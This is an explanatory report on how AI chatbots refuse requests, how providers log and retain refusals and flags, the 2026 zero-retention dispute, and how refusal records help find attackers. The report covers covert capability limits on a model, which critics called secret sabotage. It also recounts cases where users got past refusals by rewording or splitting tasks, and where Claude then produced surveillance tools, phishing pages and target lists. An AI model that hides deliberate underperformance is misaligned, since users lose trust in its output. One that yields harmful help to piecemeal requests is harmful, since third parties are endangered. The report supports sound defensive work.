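# Logging refused AI requests: what refusals reveal about attackers and what keeping them means for privacy

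## What a refused request is and what record it leaves

Companies that run AI chatbots set rules on how people may use them, and their systems decline some requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibits uses such as threats, weapons development and the destruction of property. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own usage policy. When either company's system declines a request, the company often keeps a record of the exchange for a time, and staff or software can search those records for people trying to misuse the service. What they find may lead to a warning, a closed account or, in some cases, a call to the police. The records also contain questions from students, novelists and nurses that happened to be worded like dangerous requests.

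A refusal here means any case where an AI service declines all or part of a request, whether the model or a separate filter decides. The definition is broad because services refuse in several ways, and each leaves a different record.

### How a service refuses

The most familiar refusal is a sentence or two of ordinary prose that gives the user an apology or an explanation instead of an answer. Developers train language models to refuse certain kinds of request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such training for requests that could help someone plan or carry out violence. This kind of refusal looks like any other reply to the software around the model, and Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* classes it as a standard text response. Counting these refusals therefore requires a person or a program to read the text.

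Other refusals come from a classifier, a program that scores how likely text is to belong to a category such as weapons or fraud. Many classifiers are AI models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can run several at once alongside a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. If a score is high enough, the system can stop the exchange before the reply begins or partway through it.

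Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the labels that developers who build on Claude can receive with a refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and a general label for other breaches of the usage policy. Not all of these concern crime. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict work on competing models, and a developer can trigger the reasoning label by asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" box before it answers, a common programming habit.

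When classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or to its successor, Fable 5.1, the system can pass the request to a less capable Claude model, which may well answer it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the topics that trigger the switch, including offensive hacking techniques and a large part of biology with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that somebody else wrote can cause the block.

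Anthropic deliberately made these boundaries broad. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, and the company accepted that many harmless ones would go to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. The number of refusals therefore depends heavily on how broad a company makes its boundaries, and a person with many refusals in July might have had very few in September for the same questions.

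A service can also answer but leave out the dangerous part, and the user may never learn that anything is missing. OpenAI does this with some questions about violence, discussing the subject without operational detail. Anthropic has a related technique called "response steering". When a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, the system adds instructions that push the model toward a safer answer.

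Fable 5 originally had a more contentious hidden refusal. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, Anthropic's safeguards limited the quality of the help without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic gave way, and the software developer Simon Willison quoted its admission that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the openness but said that dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better.

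### Refusals and flags

A flag is a mark that an automated system puts on a request or account that may break the rules. Flagging is separate from refusal, though companies' own wording encourages readers to confuse them. For example, the setting that controls fallback in Claude's apps reads "Switch models when a message is flagged". When a classifier blocks a request, the request is both flagged and refused. But a model can write a refusal without any detector flagging the exchange. A detector can also flag a conversation in which the model answered every question because, as OpenAI points out, some risks only appear across many messages that look harmless individually.

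Anthropic records whether a request was potentially harmful separately from whether Claude refused it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which the system gives Claude a short instruction after each reply to assess the conversation. Claude returns a judgement on whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence of explanation. An answered request can therefore rank higher for review than a refused one, and may deserve to, because nothing stopped it.

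The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | A teenager asks for a program to steal classmates' passwords. A classifier blocks the reply and marks the request. | An office worker asks for a cruel poem about a named colleague. The model declines in a sentence, and no detector marks the exchange. |
| Not refused | A novelist asks a dozen questions about past kidnappings. The model answers them all, and a monitoring system marks the conversation for review. | A cook asks how long to boil an egg. |

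Requests that fall back to another model are hard to place in the grid. When a pharmacologist's question moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5, it is flagged, refused by the first model and possibly answered in full by the second, all within a minute. A flag also does not establish a violation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice to users of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found one.

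### One question, from the keyboard to the log

A hypothetical nursing student revising for a pharmacology exam asks a chatbot on her phone how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. The steps that follow combine practices that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and any one company may not follow all of them.

Her phone sends the question to the company's servers, where the system joins it to the earlier conversation and to her account. The connection also carries her network address, which the server uses to return its reply. Classifiers then score the text. A biology classifier might have stopped this question in June, but since August Anthropic has let more educational and clinical questions through to Fable 5, although toxicology questions still fall back. The wording would fit a student, a poisoner or someone thinking about suicide, and the model has little to tell them apart.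 If the classifiers let the question through, the model explains in general terms why overdoses are dangerous, leaves out the amount and adds the number of a crisis line.

The system then scores the finished exchange. With a self-assessment like Anthropic's, the result might be "possible self-harm", a medium priority, "refused: yes", and a line such as "User asks for a fatal dose and gives no reason." That line is an inference about the student, not something she wrote, and it may be the first thing a reviewer reads.

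The question, the reply and the scores then go into the abuse-monitoring log, which is the record of prompts, answers and scores that a provider keeps in order to find misuse. The term comes from OpenAI, whose data guide for developers says such logs may hold prompts and responses as well as information that its systems derive from them, such as classifier outputs. By this point the student's one question has produced or drawn in five kinds of data:

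- the text of the question, with whatever else she typed or pasted into the conversation;
- the answer, including the part that declines;
- the score, with any category, priority and explanation that came with it;
- her account details, such as an email address and payment information;
- her network address, which gives a rough location and which her internet provider may be able to match to a household.

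Refusals also leave smaller traces. On Anthropic's developer service, the response to a blocked request still includes the amount of input text. As of September 2026, the company charged for biology refusals even when the model had produced nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When a request falls back to another model, the service keeps a record of which model took over for about an hour. It uses a hash, a short code computed from the conversation, and does not store the words.

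If the score is high or several flags build up, a person may review the exchange. OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer examination or ban the user, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A reviewer who scrolled up from the student's question and found twenty others about dosage calculations would probably dismiss it. If the student had asked it from a new account with no history, the reviewer would have only the question. Under the standard terms for its developer service, OpenAI deletes the log entry after about a month unless it has a legal or safety reason to keep it longer.

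Flags can also change how a system treats the next request. Some versions of OpenAI's products have shown users notices that their conversations "have multiple flags" for possible biological or cybersecurity risk, and recent account activity can affect whether a user sees an extra check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stronger measure for hacking, in which accounts that the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one means of reducing mistaken blocks. These practices make a history of refusals harder to interpret as evidence, because an account with many refusals may belong to a persistent attacker or to someone whom the company began to refuse more readily after a few early flags.

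### The same question by other routes

In a consumer app, the student deals directly with the AI company, which can hold all five kinds of data. If she instead uses a revision app built on an OpenAI model, the app maker pays for access through a developer interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The app maker knows who she is, while OpenAI sees the developer's account and the text of her question, which usually arrives from the app maker's servers rather than her phone.

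OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a code that stays the same for one user, made by hashing a username or email address. OpenAI can then follow one person's activity without receiving a name. But someone who already has an email address and knows the hashing method can compute the code and look for a match.

Developers have a practical reason to send the identifier. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 lead to an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the developer's whole organisation loses access to the model. With an identifier, OpenAI can block the one user instead. The developer may also hold a second record. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude to monitor how often refusals occur so that they can find problems in their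 prompts, and a company that follows this advice will know which of its users' questions Claude declined.

A teaching hospital might give the student access under an enterprise contract. Some contracts include zero data retention, which means the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, with stated exceptions. OpenAI leaves approved customers' text out of its abuse-monitoring logs but still checks for abuse. For cybersecurity, it adds measures that act on each request as it arrives, and a customer that sends enough suspicious traffic can still lose access.

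Anthropic has been less willing to do without the record for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models*, whose list has included Fable 5.2 since November 2026, argues that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. It therefore requires the company to keep prompts and answers by default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. Anthropic's longer-term answer is a system that flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Kovacs (2026) reported its public beta in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The student's question would then be stored with the hospital, which may also be her future employer.

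She could avoid all of these companies by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines without its maker seeing the requests. The model might still decline her question, because the files include whatever it learned in training. She would need no account, no company classifier would check her question, and the only log would be what her own software saved. But this holds only if she runs the model on a machine she controls. *Safety and security*, a guide from the Triton AI service at the University of California, San Diego, shows developers how to use an OpenAI classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, to check requests against a policy they write themselves. The classifier runs on the university's service, so the requests go there.

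Unless the student runs the model at home, someone else may hold a record of her request and the refusal. That could be an AI company, an app maker or a hospital. Each has its own reasons to look at the record, so it matters who may use it and for what.

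## What AI companies keep and for how long

Companies that sell AI models to developers usually delete prompts and answers after one to three months. They can keep flagged ones for years, while a special contract can reduce the period to almost nothing. A refusal rarely changes how long companies keep a record, because they set the period by product, model, contract or flag.

Anthropic publishes longer fixed retention periods than OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer plans, the company keeps a conversation until the user deletes it and then removes it from storage within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same two-year and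 seven-year limits for businesses.

If a classifier flagged the nursing student's question about painkillers in December 2026, Anthropic could keep her words until December 2028 and the classifier's score until December 2033. For the last five years, it could have the score without the question, and so could no longer check whether the score was fair. Under both policies, an automated flag can start these periods without a person confirming it. Anthropic doesn't promise in either policy to delete the record early if a reviewer dismisses the flag.

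Anthropic's rule for ordinary developer traffic is less clear. In the June 2026 version of its business policy, Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days. Its *API and data retention*, as it stood in early December, describes conversation content as "not retained by default" except for the company's strongest models. But the same guide lists zero data retention as an arrangement customers must request, which would have little point if Anthropic already stored nothing. The cautious reading is that Anthropic can keep an ordinary request for up to 30 days.

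### The same model under different rules

Google has different rules for independent developers and cloud customers. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts, their context and the answers for 55 days when developers use the Gemini API, its developer interface, or AI Studio, where they can try out the models. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, logs prompts to most Gemini models only when classifiers find something suspicious, but can then keep them for up to 90 days. This rule applies to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms, while those with a separate master agreement are exempt by default.

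Cloud companies also resell other companies' models, and their logging rules can differ from the maker's. OpenAI by default logs all requests from developers who buy from it directly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. It keeps Bedrock traffic to OpenAI's closed models only if a classifier has flagged it, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Google Cloud logs every prompt to OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and every answer. All three companies keep these records for up to 30 days, but a harmless question to an OpenAI model would normally leave no abuse-monitoring record on Bedrock and a full one on Google Cloud.

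The companies also differ on who receives the records of Claude Fable 5 traffic. AWS keeps all traffic to the model and does not share it with Anthropic. Google Cloud requires customers to turn on sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but according to Anthropic's guide, the retained data stays inside the cloud provider's environment. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the records on Google's systems. That would fit Google Cloud's statement that it and the model's maker both run automated tools on the logs.

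The table sets out the main rules, with the month for which each version is known to be current.

| Service and customer | What the provider keeps | Period | Who may read it | What extends it | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer service (November 2026) | Prompts, answers and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days | Automated systems and staff | Legal duty, or protection of OpenAI's services or other people | With OpenAI's approval |
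| Anthropic, consumer plans (July 2026) | Conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No access rule in the retention policy | A flag (text 2 years, scores 7 years), law, disputes; permission to train (5 years, de-identified) | From training, but not from retention after a flag |
| Anthropic, developer service, most models (June 2026) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | No access rule in the retention policy | A flag (text 2 years, scores 7 years), law, features that store data | With Anthropic's approval |
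| Anthropic, strongest models, direct business access (December 2026) | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers after a flag | A flag, a safety investigation, law | Customer-held storage or temporary zero retention, if eligible |
| Google, Gemini API and AI Studio (February 2026) | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | Authorised employees after a flag | None given | None given |
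| Google Cloud, most Google models (undated) | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | Authorised employees | None given | Automatic under a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI (undated) | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated tools, and authorised Google employees after a flag | None given | If the model's maker approves |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock (November 2026) | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | None given | On request, if eligible |
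| AWS, Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock (November 2026) | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems, and possibly AWS staff after a flag | None given | Until 31 December 2026, if eligible |

Google Cloud may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days when customers use a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. It stores these logs inside the customer's environment and exempts customers with a master agreement from human review.

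### Refusals without a period of their own

None of these providers sets a specific retention period for refusals. The office worker who asked for a cruel poem about a colleague was refused but not flagged, so Anthropic's ordinary retention period would apply. The novelist who asked about kidnappings got every answer but was flagged, and if the flag marked a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic could keep that conversation for two years. If an OpenAI model on Bedrock refuses in plain prose and raises no flag, the refusal would not enter the abuse-monitoring log. Anyone who wants to study refusals would have to find them in a general log before it expires, or save them separately.

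It is less clear how long Anthropic keeps a conversation when a classifier moves a biology question from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic's two-year limit applies to conversations that its systems flag "as violating our Usage Policy", and a virologist's question may break no rule. But the setting in Claude's apps describes the switch as flagging a message, and Anthropic does not specify in its retention policies whether the two-year limit covers such cases. If a pharmacologist's work triggers the biology classifier every day, those conversations could be kept for either a month or two years.

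Some retention periods have no fixed end. OpenAI can keep developers' logs beyond 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", and sets no maximum. Both of Anthropic's policies also allow retention beyond two years as needed to combat violations.

OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to its developer service and may not apply to ChatGPT. Neither the company's developer guide nor its August 2026 announcement on retention sets a period for keeping flagged ChatGPT conversations.

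A refusal can also be stored outside the abuse-monitoring log. Developers can have OpenAI store whole conversations so that an app can resume them later, and some of these copies stay until the developer deletes them. Anthropic offers businesses a compliance service that can store transcripts of staff sessions in tools such as Claude Code, its programming assistant. It keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for six years unless the employer has set another period. An employee's refused request could therefore be deleted from the safety log within a month but stay in the employer's compliance records for six years.

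### The dispute over zero retention in 2026

Until June 2026, a business with a zero-retention agreement could generally use Anthropic's newest models without Anthropic keeping its prompts and answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is limited to approved partners. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for both, wherever customers bought access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the rule as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. The rule applied only to the new models, and customers could keep using older ones on their existing terms. They could also turn on retention for a single workspace without changing the others.

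Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* named the kinds of misuse Anthropic hoped to find by comparing requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. After a flag, a small group of approved reviewers could open them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. The company would delete everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

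Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The dispute that followed was therefore between AI companies and their business customers, who had contracts to defend and could switch providers.

Many of those customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft and other companies restricted internal use of the models. It also said that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

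Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the complaints more specifically and gives more weight to paperwork and access. A company that adds another holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that is not yet public. A bank might accept that somebody should check a flagged conversation but insist that one of its own staff do it.

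In a risk report published in mid-August, Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted that passage a week later, on the day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, declined to adopt a similar policy.

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would continue to offer zero retention to eligible developers and businesses for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across stored requests and send OpenAI only a limited warning, without the text of the requests.

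OpenAI accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Both companies wanted to compare requests over time, but they disagreed about whether the AI company needed to keep the text to do it.

Axios noted that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to people on ChatGPT's Free plan or its paid Go, Plus and Pro plans.

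Anthropic changed its policy on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1, and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for monitoring conversations in customers' own cloud storage. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that the safeguards could match the protection of zero retention and still let the company police malicious use.

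Anthropic's interim offer covered Fable but not Mythos, and only for eligible customers, so the headline of Willing's article overstates the change by saying that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Anthropic also limited the offer to customers' own internal business applications and reserved the right to withdraw it, for example after misuse. An October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* kept the 30-day rule and added an exception for organisations that had been told they were eligible.

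Customers and competition both seem to have pushed Anthropic towards the change. Willing presents it as a response to pushback that followed OpenAI's move. But Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents security chiefs at the largest American banks. That work is unlikely to have all happened in the 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's offer may have affected the timing more than the design.

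### Where the rules stood in November and December

Anthropic's 30-day retention default for its strongest models was still in force in early December and covered six models, including the newly added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that customer-held storage had become available to enterprises.

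Two days later, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that eligible customers could use the public beta through Anthropic's own developer platform, Amazon and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies could not review the conversations. Customers had to pay for the storage.

They also lose some functions. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's developer service does not accept new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing, and does not run the company's hosted agents. A firm that depends on either may prefer 30 days of retention to losing it.

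AWS has set 31 December 2026 as the end of interim zero retention for Bedrock customers using Fable 5 and 5.1. After that date, it plans to keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days for automated checks, while the new programme is meant to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys. A hospital that has relied on the interim terms should therefore find out before January where its records will be stored.

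OpenAI's position in November was also more complicated than its August promise. Its developer guide listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage, but in the same guide OpenAI reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers.

OpenAI offers two arrangements that keep a customer's prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring lets the customer go on using features that save conversations. Zero Data Retention also switches off the setting that stores responses for later use. In return for either arrangement, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

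OpenAI can then declare a model ineligible for either arrangement if it gives the affected customer advance written notice. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least one OpenAI service, the retained material can include a sample of requests as well as flagged ones, so it may contain a customer's harmless questions.

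OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer where reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers mark as a possible violation, and people may read that content. The customer's other traffic stays under the original terms.

These clauses narrow the gap between the two companies. Anthropic keeps customers' text by default for its strongest models but grants exceptions, while OpenAI offers zero retention to approved customers but can withdraw it. A business with no history of trouble will probably still notice a large difference, but both companies can keep a customer's text when they think the danger is serious enough.

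### What zero retention leaves behind

Even where a zero-retention agreement is in force, a provider can keep several things:

- Images that a classifier suspects of showing child sexual abuse. OpenAI retains them for manual review under every arrangement, and American law requires it to report apparent abuse material. AWS may also store and review such images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. The exception concerns images, so a refused written request does not fall under it.
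- Text that Anthropic's automated systems flag. Anthropic may keep it for up to two years under a zero-retention agreement, and also under its separate arrangement for American health data.
- Results from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic keeps these in order to enforce its usage policy, even when it stores none of the text.
- Anything that the law obliges the provider to keep.
- Data from features that cannot work without storage, such as uploaded files. A customer who uses one of these steps outside the agreement for that data, and Anthropic warns that its system may not block the request.

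Because of the exception for flagged text, a "zero" retention agreement offers much less than a reader might expect. A law firm could sign one, have a lawyer ask about a client's alleged fraud, set off a classifier and leave the exchange on Anthropic's systems until 2028. Anthropic would delete most of the firm's traffic as promised, but the exchange it kept would be one of the most sensitive.

Customer-held storage may close this gap, but Anthropic's statements about it are not yet consistent. Pogorelec reports, citing the company, that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage. The December developer guide, under a heading about retention "regardless of arrangement", still allows flagged content to be kept for two years and makes no exception for the new system. A customer with confidential files would want the contract to specify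 which statement applies.

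## The case for using refusals to find attackers

AI companies keep records despite disputes over retention because their safety teams use them to find attackers. At Anthropic, a threat intelligence team does this work. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how and why, gathered to stop them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. It investigates, tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve the safeguards. A refused request can be one of those leads.

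Anthropic and OpenAI both argue for comparing requests over time, whether or not the model answered them, rather than keeping only the refusals. Refusals matter within that record because the system has already classified those requests as unacceptable.

### From one refusal to a pattern

A refusal stops one request, but the person who made it can try again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives several examples. One user, whom Anthropic links to Chinese security organs, asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A reviewer who saw only the first exchange would have concluded that the safeguards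 had worked.

Serious misuse can also consist of requests that each look harmless. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Each request seemed mundane by itself, but Anthropic concluded that the manager was buying European-made goods through third countries to get around trade controls, probably for Russian government and defence customers. OpenAI makes the same point about people who "repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or disguise threats as routine research".

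A provider that deletes each request as soon as it answers has nothing to compare the next one with. Anthropic therefore argues that "it is not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even better filters will not stop every attack. They borrow a model from computer security, where teams watch a company's machines continuously and expect some attacks to get through. Filters judge particular inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, so they can miss an attack that develops across a whole system. Testing before release covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. The paper is mainly about businesses that build applications on language models, so its argument would also give a bank with a customer chatbot a reason to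 log refusals.

### What a run of refusals can reveal

Suppose two accounts each have six refusals. The first belongs to a toxicology lecturer who asked about six different poisons over a month. The second sent one request in six different wordings within ten minutes. A reviewer who saw only the number of refusals could not distinguish the two accounts, and would need the text and times of the requests to do so.

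Zhang and colleagues propose two indicators for this kind of misuse. The first is similarity between a new request and ones that the system has already denied. A common way to measure it is to have software turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program can then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

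cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A reworded request can therefore score high even if it shares few words with the original. The paper sets no threshold for denied requests. It suggests a threshold of 99 percent similarity for a different problem, in which someone makes tiny changes to a request to force a system to repeat heavy computation.

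The second indicator is a rapid change of purpose. A classifier labels the apparent intent of each request, and the system looks for jumps within a session, such as a move from ordinary questions to running code or accessing sensitive data. In the paper's example, someone asks a company's travel assistant for a sample phishing email, supposedly for a security test. After several refusals, the user gradually steers the assistant towards harmful content. A filter that has no record of the earlier requests may classify the later ones as mild.

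Zhang and colleagues propose these indicators but do not test them. They concede that legitimate complex instructions may be indistinguishable from malicious ones. A nursing student who rewords her question about painkillers three times would produce the same pattern of near-duplicate requests as an attacker. To deal with this problem, Zhang and colleagues suggest ranking alerts by severity and reconstructing the sequence of events before deciding what to do.

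Comparing refusals across accounts can reveal more than checking each account alone. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. If someone spreads attempts across that many accounts, each account may have too few refusals to attract attention, but the same refused request from a dozen accounts would stand out.

One example of repeated attempts involves distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Without Anthropic's permission, an AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The first requests were in effect a test, and a company that noticed the rejections in time could have prepared for the larger campaign.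 Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the test before that campaign began.

Refusals may also help customers with stolen credentials. Developers' programs connect to a model with an API key, which works much like a password. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took such a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Separately, Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with the key owners' own.

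If one of those keys belonged to a payroll company that had no hacking requests refused in a year and then had forty refused in one night, the company would almost certainly want to know. Anthropic's system for customer-held storage looks for signs of stolen credentials, among other things, and sends the alert to the customer. The argument for monitoring is probably easiest to accept here, because the system protects the same customer whose records it checks.

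### What happened in documented cases

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. That description does not distinguish refusals from other signals. The September 2026 report gives more detail on individual cases, and in one of them a refusal clearly started the investigation.

In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but the applicants intended to do the work at a military research institute, and Anthropic's staff decided to investigate further.

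Anthropic's staff investigated a blocked request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had built a way to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform normally used a zero-retention service, which hid what its users were asking. Anthropic's wording suggests that the blocked request came by another route, which may be why its staff could investigate it.

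Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and informed other AI labs and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents. It also wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The refusal led Anthropic to a hidden service, but not to proof of a weapons plot. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it accepts that similar work could lead to better vaccines.

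In a second case, a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake social media accounts and a fake news site. Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including after it identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. The user negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. Anthropic removed the account and used what it found to map the rest of the operation. Anthropic credits the discovery to "internal detections", which could mean refusals, flags on answered requests or something about the account itself.

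The third case illustrates why refusals might be useful. An Iranian user with free accounts spread across 16 organisations was building surveillance software to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into smaller tasks across later sessions, and Claude helped produce fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes. A reviewer who had connected the early refusals to the later coding tasks would have had good reason to stop the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with public and private partners, but it does not report what first drew its attention to them, so the case is not evidence that refusals helped.

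In the Central African Republic, a refusal seems not to have led Anthropic to the attacker. A Russian-speaking user producing propaganda for a local radio station asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. Although that request is among the most alarming in the report, Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

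Anthropic does not name a refusal as the first clue in any of the report's nine influence operations either. It attributes two of the discoveries to outside tips and the other seven to its own detections or investigations.

### Repairing filters and warning others

Refusal records are useful even when nobody is attacking. To make a filter narrower, engineers need examples of harmless requests that it blocked, which they can find only among the refusals. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier gives an idea of how much correction is possible. Anthropic also argues that a person who reviews a flag can clear a false positive, meaning a harmless request or user wrongly treated as malicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a record of refusal decisions to find the opposite fault, where a software update has accidentally switched off a working filter.

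Finding a filter's mistakes is a strong reason to study refusals but a weaker reason to keep them under people's names, because an engineer can see that a filter wrongly blocked a question about snake venom without knowing who asked it.

Warning other companies is harder without some information about the attacker. In the chikungunya case, the request went to a competitor after Claude refused it, and the competitor might not have known that another company had already declined it. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable after its safeguards got in their way. Anthropic saw them turn to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

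AI companies both send and receive warnings about misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic used the tip to find an account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion.

Sometimes no single company can see a whole scheme. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, another company's model to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details about the apps. It published domain names, a network address and app identifiers, but no private conversations. Companies can share some useful warnings this way without sharing what users wrote, although somebody at Anthropic probably had to read conversations to work out what those addresses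 were for.

Defenders of monitoring can also argue that a judgement about privacy should count the people attackers target, as well as the person typing. In two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked to the fake daters on apps that advertised themselves as fully human. The politically motivated hacker copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Users of an AI service can read the company's privacy policy and go elsewhere, but the people they target, who never chose to use the service, don't have that option.

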